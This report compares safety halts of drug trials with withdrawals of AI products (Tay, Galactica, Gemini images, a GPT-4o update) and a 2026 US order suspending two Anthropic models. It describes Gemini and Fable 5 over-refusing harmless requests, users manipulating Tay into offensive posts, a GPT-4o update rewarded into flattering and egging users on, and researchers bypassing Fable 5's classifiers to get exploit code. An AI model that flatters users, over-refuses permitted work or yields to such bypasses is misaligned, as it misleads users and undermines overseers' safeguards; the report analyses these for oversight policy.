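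Gelsinger received the highest dose. According to *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*, he developed a severe immune reaction within 24 hours and died of organ failure four days after the infusion.

A second participant received the same dose and survived. *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* reports that this person had only a temporary rise in interleukin-6, a cytokine, whereas Gelsinger's level stayed very high. Nobody knows why they reacted differently, but Gelsinger's blood may have contained something that made him especially vulnerable. In a later experiment, researchers mixed the virus with blood he had given before the treatment and added the mixture to immune cells, which then released unusually large amounts of interleukin-6. The difference between the two participants shows a weakness of sentinel dosing. If the other participant had been the sentinel, the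 mild reaction would have encouraged the researchers to go ahead.

Two rhesus monkeys given the therapy had developed similar fatal liver damage, a warning noted in *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. The FDA inspected the trial and found that the researchers had failed to report significant safety information, failed to obtain proper informed consent, enrolled ineligible patients and changed the trial plan before the ethics committee approved the changes, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. Critics also pointed to the researchers' financial interest in a good result.

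The FDA then halted all the trials at the university's gene therapy institute. Several of the failings were in how the researchers ran the study, so the same failings could have endangered participants in other trials, whatever virus or gene those trials used.

### Rennes, 2016

The company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 in Rennes for the Portuguese drug maker Bial. The drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped to use it against pain, anxiety and other conditions. Volunteers first took single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm, according to *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016). The next part of the trial tested repeated doses. Six people on the highest repeated dose had serious adverse events after five or six daily doses. One died, and others suffered severe brain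 damage.

Some of these volunteers received another dose after the first to fall ill had gone into hospital. Staggering the start dates could have done little about the earlier doses. If a drug causes harm only after the fifth daily dose, a sentinel who starts one day ahead falls ill when the others have already taken four. To protect them fully, the sentinel would have to finish the course first. A simpler safeguard is to suspend dosing whenever a participant falls seriously ill, until the doctors know why. This would have spared the other volunteers their last dose, though it wouldn't have helped the first.

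Reviewers disagree about whether the animal tests gave a warning. *Beyond Body Weight* argues that animals had tolerated the drug adequately and that the damage came from its effects on enzymes other than FAAH. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes several animal deaths as researchers raised the dose, and poor coordination and weakness even at doses below the toxic range. Deaths are weak evidence in studies designed to find the highest tolerable dose, but the neurological signs at lower doses were a reason to increase the human dose slowly. *Beyond Body Weight* also recommends slow dose increases, as well as brain imaging and continuous monitoring in early trials of drugs that act on the brain.

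### The National Institutes of Health, 1993

Fialuridine was a treatment for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Four earlier trials had found no toxicity, according to *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*. In 1993 researchers started a Phase 2 trial in which 15 patients were to take the drug daily for six months, far longer than in the earlier trials.

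For eight weeks, the virus responded to fialuridine and the patients had few side effects. The researchers stopped the trial by week 13, but the drug had already begun to destroy some patients' livers. Peltz and Glenn report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that seven patients developed liver failure. Five of them died, and the other two needed emergency transplants.

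Fialuridine damaged mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* explains that the drug interfered with the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA, so cells gradually ran short of that DNA. Mouse studies did not reveal the danger, possibly because mouse mitochondria lack a protein that lets the drug into human mitochondria. Peltz and Glenn later gave fialuridine to mice with human liver cells, and these mice developed liver failure. The FDA now recommends that developers of antiretroviral drugs, which include compounds related to fialuridine, test for mitochondrial damage before human trials.

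The disaster also changed how researchers saw an earlier study, in which 67 patients had taken fialuridine for two to four weeks without apparent liver damage. Within six months of treatment, three had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Because the patients already had hepatitis B, a death from liver disease might not have seemed suspicious. After 1993, investigators concluded that the drug might have caused these deaths long after the patients stopped taking it.

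### What a halt could do for people already dosed

Halting the London trial could not help the six men, because each had already received his whole dose within a few minutes. Their treatment included ventilation, dialysis and high doses of steroids. The cytokine release subsided after the first steroids, but Suntharalingam and colleagues could not show how much the drugs had helped because there were no untreated patients for comparison. The suspension kept the 18 later volunteers from receiving five, 20 or 50 times as much TGN1412, though the 14-day wait between groups would probably have protected them without an order from the MHRA.

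Gelsinger too had received his entire treatment in one infusion, which nobody could remove from his liver.

When a drug is taken repeatedly, a halt can still reduce the total dose, and the fialuridine trial offers some evidence that this limits harm. Peltz and Glenn report no sign of toxicity in five participants who had taken the drug for less than four weeks. Of the other ten, who took it for longer, seven had liver failure. The numbers are small, and the deaths after the earlier study show that a short course was not reliably safe, but the halt probably saved some of the patients who had taken the least. In Rennes, one fewer dose might have lessened the injuries, but nobody can tell from six people whose damage may already have begun.

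People who have already taken a drug depend on arrangements made before the trial. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that any trial with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm take place in a hospital with full intensive care, and that healthy volunteers in first-in-human trials have insurance. Participants also need long follow-up, because a patient who felt well on the last day of fialuridine treatment could still die of its effects months later.

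## Why did companies pull Tay, Galactica, Gemini's images of people and a GPT-4o update?

Researchers stopped the drug trials of 1993 to 2016 because participants had fallen seriously ill. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI pulled the four AI products below after people complained about what the products had written or drawn. No regulator ordered the companies to do so, and none had said beforehand what would make it pull a product.

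| Product | Time from release to first action | What the company switched off | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, March 2016) | Less than a day | The whole chatbot | Nothing |
| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Two or three days | The public demo | The model, for researchers |
| Gemini's images of people (Google, February 2024) | About three weeks | Pictures of people | The rest of the Gemini app |
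| GPT‑4o update (OpenAI, April 2025) | Between three and four days | The new version | ChatGPT, with the previous version |

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way a teenage girl writes. The company described it as an experiment in how computers and people converse, and aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds. Anyone could talk to it on Twitter and some other messaging services, and Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

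Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News, for *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, that Tay had filters for vulgar language, and it gave fixed, harmless answers on a few sensitive subjects. But it had little protection against users who set out to make it offensive. They fed it racist and sexist statements, often by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and it was soon posting sympathetic references to Hitler. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute, so Microsoft's staff could not have read them all before they appeared.

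Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day and had deleted most of its tweets by Thursday afternoon, according to Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* (2016). The company blamed a "coordinated effort" by some users. Two specialists interviewed for the article thought Microsoft should have expected this, but they disagreed about what had happened inside the chatbot. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said Tay hadn't learned to be racist and had probably just reflected what people told it. Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots for another company, called it a good example of machine learning and said systems that learn from their input need constant maintenance.

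If Hammond was right, Microsoft could have found the fault before release by asking its own staff to provoke Tay. But on Sinders's account, Tay's behaviour could have changed after any test, so someone needed to watch it for as long as it was online.

Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users. But staff accidentally reactivated Tay during testing on 30 March. The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016) reports that Tay sent hundreds of users the same message, telling them they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft made the Twitter account private and stopped the chatbot again. It never relaunched Tay, but released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

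A provider can easily switch off a hosted model, but that also makes it easy to switch the model back on by mistake. A drug trial could hardly restart by accident, because doctors would have to give out the drug again.

### Galactica

Meta built Galactica, a language model for science, and released a public demo in November 2022. The company trained the model on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of which came from scientific papers. Meta said Galactica could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles.

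Galactica's developers had tested it more thoroughly than Microsoft appears to have tested Tay. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) compared the model with other language models on several standard tests. One test used 1,508 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would give the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability in half the pairs. Galactica did so in 60.5% of them, compared with 67.2% for a version of OpenAI's GPT‑3 and 69.5% for OPT, an earlier Meta model. Galactica was also less likely than the other models to continue a text in a toxic way.

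Its results for truthfulness were much worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance, the largest version of Galactica chose the right answer 26% of the time. OPT scored 21%, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that Galactica's score was still low. They also knew that language models can hallucinate, or blend information into false statements. TruthfulQA did not measure how well Galactica summarised science, so it could not predict how often the demo would be wrong. Even so, getting nearly three-quarters of these questions wrong made the model a doubtful choice for a public reference tool.

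Within hours of Galactica's launch, scientists were sharing its biased and incorrect results on social media, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* (2022). In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, researchers report asking it about their own fields. It used the right technical terms but got the details wrong, for example by mixing up two related algorithms. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* describes Galactica's articles citing nonexistent papers, some attributed to real authors. Galactica could also be too cautious. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters.

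Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November. Most accounts say it lasted three days, although *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* says two. The company's statement, which *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces, thanked people for their feedback and said Meta had "paused the demo for now". It did not mention any fault. Researchers could still get the model, and people could keep running downloaded copies.

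Meta continued to defend Galactica after withdrawing the demo. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said it was a demo, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that Galactica had always been a research project. She said its scientific training made it hallucinate less than other models, and that Meta had removed the demo to avoid misleading people. She admitted that the company had probably misjudged people's expectations, and that it had not published a guide to responsible use.

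Pineau may be right about the error rate, but that doesn't answer the critics' objection that Galactica's mistakes looked like reliable science. As the researchers in The Conversation argued, a summary that only an expert can check is of no use to someone who needs the subject explained. Meta is also partly responsible for the expectations Pineau called too high, since its publicity had promised summaries of the academic literature.

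### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using a model called Imagen 2. By 23 February it had stopped the app from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the decision that day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Users had complained, and he agreed that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive.

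Google had adjusted the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. It also wanted to avoid showing people of only one ethnicity. If a user simply asks for football players, a varied group is reasonable. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, limits who should appear. Google's adjustment did not allow for this, so the app sometimes varied people's appearance when it should not have.

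The feature also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, treating some harmless requests as sensitive and refusing them. Fixing both faults is harder than fixing either alone, because loosening the controls might have reduced refusals but also brought back the narrow range of people that the controls were meant to prevent.

Google's response resembled a partial hold. It switched off images of people and left the rest of the app running, including text answers. Raghavan described how Google had tuned the feature but mentioned no tests before its release, and he promised extensive testing before it returned. He also warned that Gemini would make more mistakes and said Google would act "whenever we identify an issue". This commits the company to respond, but lets it decide what counts as an issue and whether to respond with a pause.

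### How the GPT‑4o update went wrong

OpenAI updated GPT‑4o in April 2025 to make the personality of ChatGPT's default model more intuitive and effective. OpenAI later explained that the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such answers could endanger people's mental health or encourage them to depend on the model emotionally or take risks.

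The cause was how OpenAI trains its updates. It takes a model already trained on a large amount of data and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, which may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

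The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means something has gone wrong, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes involving user memory (information kept from a person's earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

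An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while users' ratings score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total score is the weighted average of the two.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
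| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

After one change shifts 20 percentage points of weight to users' ratings, the candid answer still scores higher. After a second change of the same size, the flattering answer scores higher, and training rewards flattery from then on. Testing each change alone would have shown the candid answer scoring higher both times.

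### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI does test the combined update as well as its parts. Before release it used four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations measured the model's skills, such as maths and coding, and aspects of its personality on prepared sets of questions.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also examined its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
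- Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model and judged how it behaved.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old one.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI's staff had been discussing this risk in GPT‑4o for some time, and the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that work part of its pre-release tests.

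The A/B test was especially poor at finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings OpenAI had just used to train the model. A new version can earn more approval by being more useful or more flattering, and the ratings do not show which. Users also rate answers one at a time, and someone may enjoy a single flattering answer but be worse off after weeks of them. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

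The experts came closest to finding the problem, though none explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI later said that launching the GPT-4o update despite their doubts had been "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wrote in a commentary on OpenAI's post that the biggest mistake seemed to be giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the experts' judgment.

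OpenAI should have given its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update more weight, because the A/B test could not show whether they were justified. If a tester dislikes a model's manner, users liking it does not show that the tester is wrong. This judgment is easier to make in hindsight. Experts may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not said how often this happens with its testers.

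### Five days in April

The update and its removal took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began to release the new version, and on Friday it finished.
- Over the next two days it monitored how people were using the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected.
- Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each conversation.
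- On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Changing the system prompt was quicker than rolling back the model because OpenAI could add an instruction for all users at once without changing the model itself. OpenAI said that this reduced much of the harm, but the model kept the tendencies it had acquired in training until the rollback removed them. Users had access to ChatGPT throughout, and the rollback returned them to the previous week's GPT‑4o. That version was not free of sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been worried about the problem before April, and the company described the restored version only as more balanced.

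### What set off each stop

In all four cases, the company had prepared for faults other than the one that appeared. Microsoft had filtered vulgar words, but users made Tay offensive by giving it offensive things to repeat. Meta had compared Galactica's bias and toxicity with those of other models, but scientists objected mainly to its false statements. Google had tried to stop Gemini from producing explicit images or showing too narrow a range of people, but it produced inaccurate images. OpenAI's strictest tests covered malicious users, but the update flattered people who had asked for ordinary help or advice. TeGenero's tests on monkeys had similarly missed the danger of TGN1412.

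The public then did the missing testing by using the products. This isn't unusual or necessarily wrong, since regulators also rely on patients and doctors to report side effects of marketed drugs. But there was no rule for acting on the reports. Microsoft called Tay's answers inappropriate, Google said its feature had "missed the mark", and OpenAI said that GPT‑4o was not meeting its expectations. Users can't tell from these judgements about the products how many bad answers, or how serious a harm, would make the company stop next time.

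OpenAI changed its rules for releasing models, promising to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version first. All these measures apply before release, and OpenAI did not say what would make it withdraw a model that passed the new checks and then caused trouble.

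A threshold does not have to be a number. The FDA also has to use judgement to decide whether a risk is unreasonable, but the regulations list its grounds for a hold, so a sponsor can cite them when disputing a decision. A ChatGPT user who thought in April 2025 that OpenAI should act sooner, or should keep the new version, had no such text to cite.

### How much is the speed worth?

Supporters of voluntary action could reply that the companies did not need a rule, because they acted faster than any formal procedure would have allowed. Microsoft stopped Tay in less than a day without having to prove that anyone had been harmed. OpenAI could change the system prompt for all users itself, whereas stopping a drug trial depends on the doctors at every site. A formal procedure might even have slowed the companies down, because a drug sponsor that pauses a trial for safety reasons risks a clinical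 hold. If Google had faced the same risk, it might have waited longer before pausing a feature it hoped to bring back soon.

This is an advantage of hosted models, but regulators are not always slow. The British regulator suspended the TGN1412 trial the next day, and the FDA can impose a hold before the first dose. None of the four companies stopped its product before release, although OpenAI had a reason to consider doing so.

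Speed also has to be judged against the number of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so at least 71 million used it on an average day. If all of them had received the new GPT‑4o and had arrived at an even rate, the update would have reached as many people as a large Phase 3 trial in less than four seconds. The actual rate was lower, but no monitoring team could have noticed the fault before the update had reached far more people than a drug trial does. A smaller release would have exposed fewer people but might not have revealed the fault, because the users in the A/B test had liked the update.

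The more serious objection is that the companies seem to have been responding to embarrassment. Raghavan called Gemini's images "embarrassing and wrong", and none of the companies' explanations cites a measurement of harm to users. The best evidence is that OpenAI kept ChatGPT online even though it also gave confident answers that were false. OpenAI had released it two weeks after Meta removed the Galactica demo, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat. If Pineau was right that Galactica hallucinated less than other models, Meta withdrew a more accurate kind of system than ChatGPT.

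There are innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI warned people about false answers when it announced ChatGPT and did not present the chatbot as a source of scientific knowledge. An invented reference may also do more damage in a tool for scientists than in a general chatbot. But these explanations are at least as much about what people expected of the two products as about how many people either one harmed.

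It would be unfair to require measured harm before a company pulls a product, and the FDA does not require it either, as its hold on evenamide showed. Embarrassment can also be a useful signal, because products that embarrass their makers are often defective. But it depends on what other people can see. A racist tweet or an absurd picture is easy to share and needs no explanation, while bad advice in a private conversation may never become public, and the person who receives it may even be grateful. The FDA stopped part of a gene therapy trial because monkeys with no apparent symptoms had nerve damage, which a company that waits for complaints would have missed.

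The GPT‑4o update is partly a counterexample, because users tended to like its fault, flattery, yet people still complained within days. They may have complained because the flattery was so extreme. A milder version could have kept pleasing users, and it would have done well in every test OpenAI then used to decide on releases.

The companies also gave up little in all four cases. Tay was an experiment, Galactica was a demo, Google lost one feature of an app, and OpenAI could return to the previous GPT‑4o. These cases show that the companies can act quickly when a product is making them look bad and they can easily do without it. They are much weaker evidence of what the companies would do if a popular and profitable model were harming a small share of its users without attracting much attention.

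## Can a government order a released AI model switched off?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, three days after their release. It did so by treating foreigners' use of the models as an export, and no court has ruled on whether that was lawful. The European Commission has an explicit power to have a general-purpose AI model withdrawn. It has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026 but does not appear to have used it.

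### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to organisations in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme, so they could look for weaknesses in software before attackers did. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has more safeguards than Mythos 5. They include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

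Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified some software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models off the market, according to Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides of the dispute. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic told the magazine that the company had received no earlier warning.

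The order arrived at 5.21 pm in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence, until further notice, to export either model or give any "foreign person" access to it, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not why the restriction was necessary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

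### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. It did not forbid Americans in the country to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Because the order also took effect at once, the company suspended both models for everyone.

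Checking individual accounts would not have solved the problem either, because many companies build Anthropic's models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee could use a model indirectly through such software.

The FDA can order a partial hold on a drug trial because the investigators know who each participant is and what dose they receive. Anthropic knew too little about its users to block only some of them, so an order that applied to some users ended up cutting off all of them.

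### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

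In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on these grounds.

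Fortune's reporting supports part of Sacks's account by confirming that the government offered Anthropic a choice between fixing the models and withdrawing them. Anthropic's statement did not mention that choice. But the 90-minute deadline makes the alleged refusal look less damning, because Anthropic eventually dealt with the bypass by training a new classifier, which it could hardly have trained and tested in that time. Amodei may well have refused to withdraw the models that afternoon, but that would not mean he refused to fix them.

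The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are correct, attackers could have used other models to do everything in the report while Fable 5 was switched off.

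Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and they covered what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not everything a determined attacker might have obtained by the same method. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but the government may have disagreed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models.

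That evaluation does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who works for neither side, wrote that the bypass was simple, according to another article in Fortune (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because many people could discover a simple method. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, but mainly because the government offered so little in reply.

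### How the models returned

Access to Mythos 5 resumed first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that there were now appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use it, but he did not mention Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter allowed access for more than 100 American institutions, named in an annex, and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again.

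One possible reason the version with fewer safeguards was released first is that the government could examine a list of a hundred institutions, but not the general public. The bypass may not have been the government's only worry. Semafor reported that officials were also concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a letter that Reuters saw and The Straits Times quotes in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he cited three commitments by Anthropic as his reasons. The company had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to inform the government of any malicious activity. Fable 5, which had been on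 the market for three days before being unavailable for almost 19, returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners.

In its own account of the settlement, Anthropic described what it had changed and what it promised to do:

- It trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests.
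- It opened a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5, and began to set up a team to monitor reports around the clock.
- With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it started work on a scale for judging bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it.
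- It promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- It promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help in drafting a voluntary standard for the industry.

Only the classifier fixed the fault that Amazon had found. Most of the other measures, and much of Lutnick's letter, concerned future models or cooperation with the government. The suspension evidently gave the government bargaining power over matters well beyond the original problem.

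*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5, after its return, refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to the weaker model and said it would try to distinguish such requests better.

### How does the directive compare with a clinical hold?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, restricts exports for use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The table compares the directive with a clinical hold.

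| | Clinical hold | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 21 CFR 312.42, a rule about stopping trials | 15 CFR 744.22 and 50 USC 4817(b)(1), on exports |
| Harm standard | Unreasonable risk to participants, or too little information to judge the risk | National security; the letter gave no specific test |
| Notice | The FDA first tries to resolve the problem, unless the danger is immediate and serious | 90 minutes, according to Fortune |
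| Written reasons | Within 30 days | No specific reasons in the letter |
| Deadline for an answer | 30 days from the sponsor's complete response | None reported |
| Route of appeal | A request to reconsider, or a lawsuit | A licence application, or a lawsuit |
| Reach | The studies named in the order | Exports and foreign nationals everywhere; in practice, all users |

Like the directive, an FDA order can come quickly and without a proven injury. The FDA can give the order by telephone, and it acted on evenamide without proof of harm. Under both kinds of order, the agency decides when the product may return.

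The important procedural difference is that the FDA's grounds are public and a sponsor learns what it must correct. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be statutory, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the directive met none of these conditions.

The two orders differ even more in purpose. The FDA stops a trial to protect the people taking the drug, whereas the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 to protect other people from what some of its users might do. Nobody claimed that using the model had injured anyone. An order on these grounds would do little about a product like the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, whose excessive flattery threatened its own users rather than national security.

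For its first two weeks, the directive also had no equivalent of the FDA's exception for participants who are safer staying on a drug. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their software lost access along with everyone else, which may have made some of their systems less safe.

### Is using a model an export?

BIS can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first making a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it covered every foreign national in the world. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy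 departments, which review licence applications.

Letting a foreigner question an AI model is much less clearly an export than sending a chip to China. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a Fable user receives answers and never sees the model's weights or source code, so calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

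The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, having access to the model is not so different from possessing it. The essay responds that programmers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from a finished program. Yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

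Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the government's authority plausible. He thinks the weights are the easiest thing to control, since they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would restrict foreign employees but not ordinary users. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as those containing information needed for a cyberattack. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards could not block such answers. Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had less reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such use.

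Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The case might have settled the question, but the company dropped it once access had returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. The government can therefore try the same method again, and the next company to receive such a letter will know little more than Anthropic did about whether it must obey.

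### What other powers does the United States have?

No US statute appears to give any agency a general power to suspend a released AI model because it is dangerous. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to create that power, with proper standards and a defined process.

Other existing laws fit no better than export controls. The Harvard Law Review essay considers economic sanctions, which already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the main sanctions statute does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. An executive order on foreign threats to communications technology also fits poorly because it is meant to keep dangerous products out of the country.

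The government has also used its power as a customer. In February and March 2026, before the dispute over Fable 5, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record the government submitted to justify these measures "slim". The measures damaged Anthropic but did not stop the public from using Claude.

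President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 deals with models before their release. It directs agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days early and agree on "trusted partners" who may use it first. The framework is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. Most companies would take that seriously after what had happened to Anthropic.

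OpenAI had already postponed the full public launch of GPT‑5.6 at the government's request and given it first to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". An informal request is even harder to challenge than the letter to Anthropic, because a court has no order to cancel.

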